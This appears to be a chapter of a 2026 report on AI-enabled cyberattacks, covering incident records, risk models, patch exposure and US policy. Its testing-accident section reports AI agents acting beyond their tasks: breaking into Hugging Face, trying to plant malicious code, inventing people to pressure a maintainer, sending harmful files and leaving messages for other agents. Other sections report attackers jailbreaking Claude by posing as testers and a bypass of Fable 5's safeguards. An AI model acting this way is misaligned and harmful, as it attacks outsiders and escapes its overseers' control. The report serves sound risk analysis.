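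Some old controllers will never get a patch because the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting them. The utility can still put such a controller on a separate network, require a second proof of identity from anyone logging in remotely, and keep records that would reveal an intruder. Anthropic recommends such measures to all network owners because they work even when a patch arrives late. They also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, but somebody has to set up the measures at each site.

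## Records of real attacks and testing accidents

Records of real attacks help fill a gap left by simulated networks and test copies, because the targets are in daily use and somebody is usually defending them. They also give some idea of which victims and tools attackers choose, which no laboratory test can measure.

### What the records miss

Suppose the water utility discovers that someone has copied its billing records. Its logs contain thousands of requests to its website within a few minutes, followed by a login with a stolen password. An AI agent could have sent those requests, but so could the kind of scanning program attackers have used for decades. The utility can't inspect the attacker's computer, so it may never find out which. Attacks have also become harder to trace. Threat analysts quoted in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*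 (2026) said that attackers increasingly write new software for each victim, so investigators can't recognise a group by its usual tools.

The utility might also keep the theft quiet to avoid embarrassment, and it can't report a theft it hasn't noticed. Counts of attacks are therefore usually too low. But the share of attacks that victims attribute to AI could be too high, because a company may find it less embarrassing to blame an advanced AI than an old password.

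A model's developer has better evidence that AI took part in an attack, because it can read its customers' requests. But it can't see requests from attackers who use a competitor's model or run an open-weight one on their own computers.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

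After people chose the targets, Claude scouted the networks, found and exploited flaws, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of this tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to get into a network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The 80–90% figure measures labour, not uplift. A well-funded group might have broken into the same networks without Claude, but it would have needed many more people to attack 30 organisations at about the same time. In the threat models described earlier, staff time was also the resource an intelligence service was most likely to lack.

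Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. If a handful means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven. This rate is a poor measure of what Claude could do, because Anthropic was banning the group's accounts during its ten-day investigation, and the targets may have been unusually well defended. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to spend time checking everything it reported.

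Security specialists criticised the report. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, told CyberScoop that the report described off-the-shelf techniques and contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attacking computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations need these traces to check whether the same group attacked them.

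The missing indicators are the more serious problem, because without them outsiders have to take most of the account on trust. Anthropic had a reason to understate the case, which reflected badly on its safeguards, but also a reason to overstate it, because it used the case to recommend AI for defence, which it sells. The complaint about ordinary techniques is fair, since Anthropic itself reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. But the case is no less important for that, because a group that needs only free tools and a commercial model is easier to imitate than one that needs its own exploits. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) also note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that independent analysts saw the novelty in how the group coordinated the tools and in the volume of work.

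### The rise in autumn 2026

For almost a year after that report, official statements showed little sign of a general increase in attacks. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

On 24 November, three British officials wrote in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents ranging from outages to attackers taking over systems. The attackers were using scaffolds that security firms had built for authorised tests, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

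The link to AI is fairly strong because the UK cyber agency could name the tools. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind an October intrusion at the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The size of the increase is less clear, since a "marked rise" could mean anything from a few dozen extra incidents to thousands.

None of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited was new, and the officials judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. But the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. To stop attacks like these, the water utility doesn't have to defend itself against unknown flaws, but it does have to fix the known ones faster than one part-time engineer may be able to.

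The security company CrowdStrike described an attack with unusually direct evidence of AI use. The attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it how to search or what to attack there. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui said the agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes, according to CyberScoop. He also said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. A single case can't show how often such a vague request works, and failed attempts are less likely to be presented at conferences.

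#### Japan's breach reports

Japan has the best numbers because companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it, which reduces under-reporting. The table combines figures from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

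| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | Under 200 a month | Under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate of reports in October was five times September's. An increase this large is unlikely to be chance, but the number of separate attacks may have risen by less, because many companies share suppliers and one intrusion can produce many reports. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes a break-in at a single supplier, Arcadia, that affected nearly 800 organisations, including at least 111 municipalities that used its disaster alerts. If 200 of those organisations had each filed a report by 16 October, that intrusion would account for about a quarter of the 830 reports.

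Government warnings in the second week of October may also have led companies to look for intrusions they had missed. But the count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, which are likely targets. The widely quoted total of 260 million people affected since April is more than twice Japan's population because it counts many people several times.

The evidence of AI use is weaker than in the British case. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office judged it highly likely that attackers had used AI to survey and breach their targets, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The office said the attackers searched websites exhaustively for a way in, then located the databases and took personal data fairly quickly. An AI agent would behave like this, but so would a skilled criminal with conventional scanning software. The Japanese figures are good evidence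 that more organisations lost data, but only moderate evidence that AI was the reason.

#### The FBI's warnings

On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek. The FBI had earlier warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, so AI involvement is plausible and fits the NCSC's account. But an attacker can target a power company without getting past its website, so the warning alone is not evidence that anyone lost power or water.

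### Accidents during testing

When a model attacks real systems during a test, the evaluators have a full log of what it did. They know that an AI carried out the attack without a criminal guiding it, which investigators of ordinary attacks can rarely establish. The targets are also organisations that had not prepared for the test. These accidents are therefore useful evidence of what models can do, although the models usually ran without the safeguards that customers face.

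#### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The agents were running with reduced safeguards in an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. They obtained login credentials, found a zero-day vulnerability and reached the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service.

Many news reports described the models as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this wording distracts from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. They say the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced a boundary. They are right that the safeguards and isolation are what need fixing, but the models still chose a target that nobody had given them. An operator who assumes that an agent will stay within an unstated limit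 could repeat the accident.

The intrusion is also evidence that a model can find an unknown flaw during an attack on a live company. But Martin reported that in most of that summer's accidents, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

#### The AISI incident

AISI had an accident of its own later that month and made it public in August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. No model broke out of its test environment to reach the internet, because the connection was already open.

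In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to strangers, one of whom grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

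Most of Mythos 5's actions against outsiders belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. That agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The runs were therefore not independent, so a fifth is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders. Errors in the instructions explain some of the behavior, because they led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task without going outside it. But agents also went outside it in some runs where they had everything they needed.

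AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. This matters for judging what the models might do elsewhere, because telling a model that the people are real might stop it if it had believed everything was part of the exercise, but might not if it already knew.

Some commentators suspected that the developers' own disclosures were publicity stunts, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. That suspicion is less plausible for AISI, since it has no model to sell and the incident exposed weaknesses in its own procedures. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detecting an incident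 after the fact would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

### Federal guidance on test environments

In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre published voluntary guidance for companies that test frontier AI models. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as the government's most detailed advice on the subject.

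The agencies ask developers to build technical limits into the test environment and to monitor it with tools the model can't reach. Developers should assess the scaffold, the host computer and the surrounding network as well as the model, since each can stop an agent from reaching the internet or reveal that it is trying to. They should also search test systems for ways an agent could keep its access and for hidden messages between agents, like those AISI's agents had left in public.

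The agencies advise companies to have a policy for when to shut down a model or a test, and to tell executives about the risks before those executives decide to pause or restart one. They also want independent auditors to examine the controls.

The hardest request to meet may be that developers not rely solely on other AI systems to monitor the model. Chris Painter, who heads the evaluation group METR, told Congress that the leading companies rely on them almost entirely, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. People could review only the riskiest actions, such as a first connection to an outside address. A firm technical limit on outside connections would leave even less to review.

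Tighter limits can make a test less realistic. A human attacker can use the whole internet, so a model that can't download a tool during a test may score lower than it would with an attacker's access. AISI is now building finer network controls to keep most of that realism, and it will require staff to justify internet access for each test. An evaluator could also copy the necessary tools into the test environment in advance, but the model might lack one that nobody thought to include.

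### Why recorded attacks look milder than laboratory results

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC called the results on AISI's hardened Zero Energy network "a significant step up in cyber capability". A week earlier, NCSC officials had found nothing novel in the attacks on British organisations. Both statements can be true, because most attackers use different models from those in the laboratory and have different aims from evaluators.

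Safeguards, which were off in AISI's tests, are part of the reason. The espionage campaign showed that they are imperfect, but they make open-weight models more attractive to criminals, even though the best open-weight models are several months behind the frontier.

Attackers also have little reason to use the strongest model if a cheap one is good enough. Suppose a criminal pays $2 to try a cheap agent on a company, and 5% of companies have a basic weakness it can exploit. Each successful break-in then costs $40 on average. A criminal who only wants money would choose these break-ins over $168 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy. The absence of zero-days from most records is therefore weak evidence that attackers couldn't find any.

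CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reported in August that XBOW, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, had found that cheaper models could now handle moderately complex tasks they had failed at about six months earlier. This could help explain why attacks became more common that autumn without becoming more sophisticated.

Crude attacks are overrepresented in the records because they are easier to detect. The NCSC noted that current tools are noisy and easy to detect, and warned that future ones may be quieter. If attackers carried out 900 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and defenders noticed 80% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones, the record would contain 720 noisy intrusions and 10 quiet ones. Quiet intrusions would make up 10% of the attacks but just over 1% of the record. The NCSC's finding that good practice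 would have stopped nearly all attacks therefore applies only to the attacks it saw.

Finally, records arrive late, because an attacker has to obtain a new model and fit it into a scaffold, the victim has to notice and report the intrusion, and investigators have to work out what happened. Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign about two months after detecting it. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may describe different trends, since the attacks used old weaknesses rather than newly found ones. If they describe the same trend, it had been under way for about two months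 before officials announced it.

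## Risk models that weigh attack against defence

Attack records arrive late, and test scores measure ability rather than harm. A risk model tries to connect the two by turning a score into an estimate of yearly loss. The simplest version multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts each × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack ten companies a year, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs the victim $2 million. A new AI model then brings in 200 more groups and triples the chance of success. Later, defenders use the same model to halve that chance, and they cut the loss per successful attack by a third because they notice intruders sooner. All the figures in this table are invented.

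| | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 10 | 1% | $2m | $20m |
| Attackers use the model | 300 | 10 | 3% | $2m | $180m |
| Both sides use it | 300 | 10 | 1.5% | $1.33m | $60m |
| Both sides use it, but no new attackers appear | 100 | 10 | 1.5% | $1.33m | $20m |

The number of attackers and their chance of success both tripled, so they contributed equally to the rise from $20 million to $180 million. But the last row shows that this model would do no net harm without the 200 new attackers, because the defenders' gains would exactly cancel the attackers' gains.

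No test of a model measures that number. A simulated network gives some idea of the chance of success, and incident records give some idea of the losses. How many people take up hacking depends on their motives, their fear of arrest and what else they could earn. An analysis in Insurance Day argues that models most plausibly increase capability and may only marginally affect anyone's intent to attack. Even if that is right, some people already have the intent and lack only the skill, and a capable agent could turn them into attackers, so the last row is not necessarily the most realistic.

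Real data on these inputs are scarce. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that researchers have widely modelled the cost of cyberattacks, but that estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete figures for the number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms or the number of resulting data breaches.

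### SaferAI's estimates

The most detailed published attempt to fill in the formula comes from SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model starts from a baseline in which attackers get no meaningful help from AI.

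One of the nine covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The baseline assumes ten criminal groups that each make 200 attacks a year. To succeed, a group has to break in, run its code, gain administrator rights, explore the network, move between machines, collect data, keep remote control, copy the data out and encrypt the originals. The researchers estimated the chance of success at each step, given success at the one before, and multiplied:

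0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, which assumes that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. If ten groups each launch 200 attacks a year and 6.4% succeed, with a loss of about $0.8 million per success, the total loss is $102 million a year.

Small improvements compound because the probabilities of the steps multiply. A model that made each of the nine steps a tenth more likely to succeed would raise the whole attack's chance of success from 6.4% to 15%.

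#### How a benchmark score enters

Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks within each of two benchmarks by difficulty. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench uses flaws that companies paid rewards for. The researchers then asked experts to suppose that a model could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate how likely an attacker using it would be to succeed at a given step. The experts also estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage on the same assumption.

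Nine of the 43 security experts the researchers approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

Each attack type required 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine people covered only the ransomware case above. For the other eight attack types, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. In the ransomware case, the only one where the two groups could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans sometimes expected an increase in total risk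 more than ten times larger than the simulated experts did. If the human experts were right, the results for the other eight attack types may be too low.

The link between score and harm is also weak in places. The researchers used Cybench to estimate the size of ransoms because some of its tasks involve encryption, but acknowledged that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. The leading models have now saturated Cybench, so the risk model's inputs that depend on it no longer distinguish between them.

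#### What the models found

With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated losses rose for seven of the nine attack types, most of all for phishing by amateurs, and fell for the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall was an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare large losses and lowered the average.

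None of the four numbers in the formula drove the increase in every case. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts attract more police attention.

The estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware against smaller businesses, the simulated experts' estimates for the AI of October 2025 implied yearly losses of between $9 million and $1.7 billion, leaving out the highest and lowest 5%. For a model that could solve every benchmark task, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the damage, which are also the inputs for which capability tests provide the least evidence. Murray and colleagues are right to advise against using the exact figures for decisions, because the ranges are so wide.

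### When the inputs affect each other

The formula treats its four inputs as independent, but attackers respond to profit. In SaferAI's baseline, each ten-person group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. If a model tripled their success rate and ransoms stayed the same size, each member would collect $630,000, and more people would probably join. Defenders respond too, since a company that had lost $800,000 to one attack would spend more to prevent the next.

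A critic raised this objection in the discussion of SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, and suggested asking experts directly for the yearly loss, since they could take such reactions into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts given a broad question might each imagine a different attack. The critic answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, the organisers' formula only hides their disagreement.

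The critic seems right about the total, because a model that leaves out reactions can be wrong by a large factor even if every input is accurate. SaferAI's approach is better for deciding what to do, since a hospital can't use a single figure for yearly loss to choose which step of an attack to block. Each method can also be used to check the other, and SaferAI hopes to use both.

SaferAI's models also leave out new defences and assume that attackers have got past all safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise sets the benefit of AI to defenders at zero and calls the resulting estimate of harm an upper bound. That description is doubtful, because the paper also warns that its method may underestimate the number of attacks once AI agents can launch them without people, so the actual harm could exceed the estimate.

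An average can also hide the worst case. Thapa and colleagues describe how failures in critical infrastructure can spread through shared software, data and suppliers, so one successful attack may cause losses at hundreds of organisations. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage, as much as 5,000 ordinary successful attacks at $2 million each. A government may care more about the chance of another NotPetya than about the average year. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such extremes separately.

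Nuclear power provides the best argument for publishing rough numbers anyway. In 1975, US regulators published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulators partly rejected it in 1979. But it had shown that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures people had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such events. A cyber risk model could likewise show which assumptions matter, long before anyone should trust its overall risk estimate.

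### The exposure window

An attack's chance of success depends partly on how long the system stays vulnerable. The exposure window is the time between when an attacker has a working exploit and when the owner installs the patch. If attackers learn of the flaw from the patch, they and the owner start work on the same day.

Suppose the water utility takes 30 days to install a patch for its gateway. If attackers need 20 days to build an exploit, the utility is exposed for 10 days. If a model lets them build it in one day, the utility is exposed for 29 days. If each exposed day carries a 0.1% chance of a successful attack through this flaw, the total chance rises from about 1% to 2.9%, even though the attackers have become better only at building the exploit.

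Building exploits even faster can add at most one day to this window, because it already takes only one day. Nearly all the exposure now depends on how quickly the utility installs patches. To get back to a 10-day window, it would have to install them within 11 days.

The average patch time can mislead. If half of all utilities install the patch in 2 days and the other half in 58, the average is still 30 days. If an exploit takes 20 days, the slow half is exposed for 38 days, and the average exposure across all utilities is 19 days. If AI cuts the exploit time to one day, the average exposure rises to 29 days. That is an increase of 10 days, compared with 19 if every utility patched in 30 days, because the slow half was already badly exposed before AI sped up the exploit.

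Zero-days are worse because attackers exploit them before a patch exists. Research cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that after such an attack is detected, a patch takes a median of 9 days and an average of 34 to become available. At the median, a utility that needs 30 days to install a patch would be exposed for 39 days after the first detected attack, plus any time the attackers had already gone unnoticed.

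Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase within months, because models like Mythos shorten the time from discovery to exploitation. The NCSC's account of that autumn's attacks, which used familiar weaknesses, fits the prediction but doesn't confirm that AI models were the cause, because many of those weaknesses may have had working exploits for years.

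### Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

Repairing an unknown flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Specialists call a second, independent discovery of the same flaw rediscovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that within a year, someone else finds and discloses about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. At that rate, a defender who repaired 1,000 unknown flaws would pre-empt about 57 such discoveries in the first year. The true rediscovery rate was probably higher, because attackers usually keep the flaws they find secret.

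AI will probably raise the rate at which different parties independently find the same flaw, because copies of a model tend to find the same flaws. A higher rate makes it more urgent to repair flaws and less attractive for an intelligence service to keep them secret.

The chance of rediscovery also affects whether finding flaws helps at all, since publishing a patch reveals the flaw to attackers. Suppose an attacker who secretly finds a flaw can use it for 200 days, while a published patch exposes the utility for 29 days. If the chance of rediscovery is 5.7%, leaving the flaw alone exposes the utility for an average of 11 days, so repairing it would make things worse. At 30%, the average rises to 60 days, and repairing it is clearly better. This calculation understates the benefit of repair in two ways. It assumes attackers exploit every patched flaw, when they exploit only a small share,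 and it ignores the chance that they will find an unrepaired flaw in a later year.

#### Evidence from Project Glasswing

Mosk's study comes closest to a real-world test. It compares 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules excluded, from six months before the April 2026 launch to six months after. The American firms' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms over a shorter period, the rise was about 40% and statistically less certain.

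Attackers did not exploit more flaws as a result. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of the American firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That figure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share, mainly because attackers were already exploiting a smaller proportion of the flaws when the firms disclosed them. Mosk takes this as a sign that the model helped defenders find flaws before attackers did.

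The fall in the share of flaws exploited is weaker evidence than it appears, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm goes from 1,000 disclosed flaws to 2,200 and attackers exploit 14 in both periods, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.6% even if the repairs prevented no attacks. The rise in disclosed flaws could therefore account for most of the measured drop. The number of exploited flaws may have stayed the same because attackers would not have found the extra flaws soon, as a low rediscovery rate would predict. Or the repairs may have prevented some attacks while attackers got better at finding other flaws.

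The study is better evidence against the fear that many more disclosures would immediately cause many more attacks. Even that result covers only a few months and mostly large vendors, and Mosk could not observe when customers installed the patches. Researchers also detect attacks on Chinese products later, with the first evidence of exploitation coming a median of 175 days after disclosure, compared with the day of disclosure for the American firms. A one-month window therefore misses most attacks on Chinese products.

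After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the American firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Rediscovery may explain the move, if the firms' own teams were finding the same flaws first. This suggests a benefit for firms without access to the model, but the evidence is only tentative because some of the decline may have begun before the launch.

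### How the balance changes as both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that an AI model that improves both attack and defence can still shift the balance between them. In their simple mathematical models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

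Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not repaired it. If defenders install every repair, the attacker has 10 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws on average. If one repair in five never reaches the machine, the average is 10 × p × (1 − 0.8p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, every repair installed | Usable flaws, 80% of repairs installed |
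|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Better tools help the attacker at first because the defender still misses most of what the attacker finds. Once both sides find nearly everything, the attacker has almost no flaws left to exploit. The last column hardly improves, though, because machines that nobody updates stay vulnerable even when the defender finds their flaws.

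The defender's eventual advantage also depends on both sides searching equally hard, which is plausible for a browser maker but not for a volunteer maintaining a free software library. It also depends on the supply of flaws running out. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little programming experience now use AI to produce software that ends up in company systems. If new code adds flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones, the program never reaches the bottom row of the table.

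Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson reached a compatible conclusion in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In their mathematical models, automating exploit writing helps attackers more than automating patch writing helps defenders, but installing patches faster could matter more than either. A maker that writes a patch sooner does not shorten the utility's 30 days between publication and installation. Writing patches sooner matters more for zero-days, which attackers are already exploiting.

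### Three reasons AI might favour attackers

Withers argued in *Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers but that three developments could reverse this.

One was cost, because if the best AI needs a lot of computing power, a defender may be unable to afford it for every system, while an attacker has to pay for only one target. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's Zero Energy network was $168. At that price, a ministry with 1,000 separate networks would pay $168,000 to test each of them once, while an attacker could pay for a single attempt on one. This puts defenders at a disadvantage when networks each have their own settings and mistakes, but it matters much less for shared software, where one search can protect every user. Costs are also falling, as the drop from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

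Withers also worried that entire attacks could be automated. Cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because sophisticated operations take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. Autonomous agents could remove that limit. The Zero Energy results make this more plausible than it was in 2025, although they don't show that an army could cut power at a chosen hour.

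The last concern was reliability, because an attacker can often tolerate mistakes that a defender cannot. How much an attacker can tolerate depends on its aim. An error like the one that ruined the controller in Forescout's test would suit a saboteur but not a spy, so unreliable AI is more useful to saboteurs.

### Gains later, losses first

A common view in 2026 is that defenders will eventually benefit more from AI but may lose ground during the transition. The long-run prediction depends on the conditions in the table: both sides find nearly every flaw, the supply of new flaws is limited, and repairs reach the machines. Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts think attackers may gain the advantage during the transition, until organisations deploy AI defences on a similar scale.

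Giving defenders the best models first is one way to shorten the transition. But CSIS's *Who Pays?* warned that such abilities may inevitably spread, and noted reports of unauthorised use of Mythos despite its restricted release. A five-month head start for defenders would be within AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag. If water utilities each updated their controllers once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year, only 42% would have an update day in those five months, and they would benefit only if the patches were ready by that day.

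The length of the transition matters as much as its outcome. In the invented example at the start, the yearly loss rose from $20 million to $60 million once both sides used the model. If it eventually falls to $10 million, each year of transition costs an extra $40 million and each later year saves $10 million, so it takes four later years to make up for each year of transition. The savings may also go to different people, since a small hospital that closes after an attack in the first year doesn't benefit from safer software in the fifth.

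## Case reports: how governments and developers used the evidence in 2026

Estimates of yearly losses are too rough for a company to use in deciding whether to release a particular model. The US government and the leading developers had to make such decisions several times in the summer of 2026. They relied on narrower evidence, mainly about what people could get from a model despite its safeguards.

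### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing AI models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others.

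The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can use it to find out whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model early to "trusted partners". The developer can also help choose these partners, who use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Under the order, a covered model could reach the public well over 30 days after the government first receives it, though news reports often describe the 30 days as the last month before public release.

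A thirty-day review is long enough to run existing tests but probably not to build new ones. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy network took about two days, but AISI had spent five months preparing the network. If a model had an ability that no existing test measured, the review could end before evaluators had built a test for it.

The order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators cooperate voluntarily. It coordinates searches for software flaws to avoid duplicated work, checks that reported flaws are real, and helps decide which to repair first and how to distribute the patches. The clearinghouse may reduce harm more than the tests do, because the maintainers who received Project Glasswing's reports had more flaws than they had time to fix. However, the Congressional Research Service's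 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next year's budget.

One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a statute authorising it. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

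The clause applies only to that section of the order, so it doesn't stop a department from restricting a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

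Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. The government learned of the report.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive ordering it to block all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. The firm warned customers to look for internal tools that called the models automatically,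 since these would stop working or might break the rules.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* said they operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

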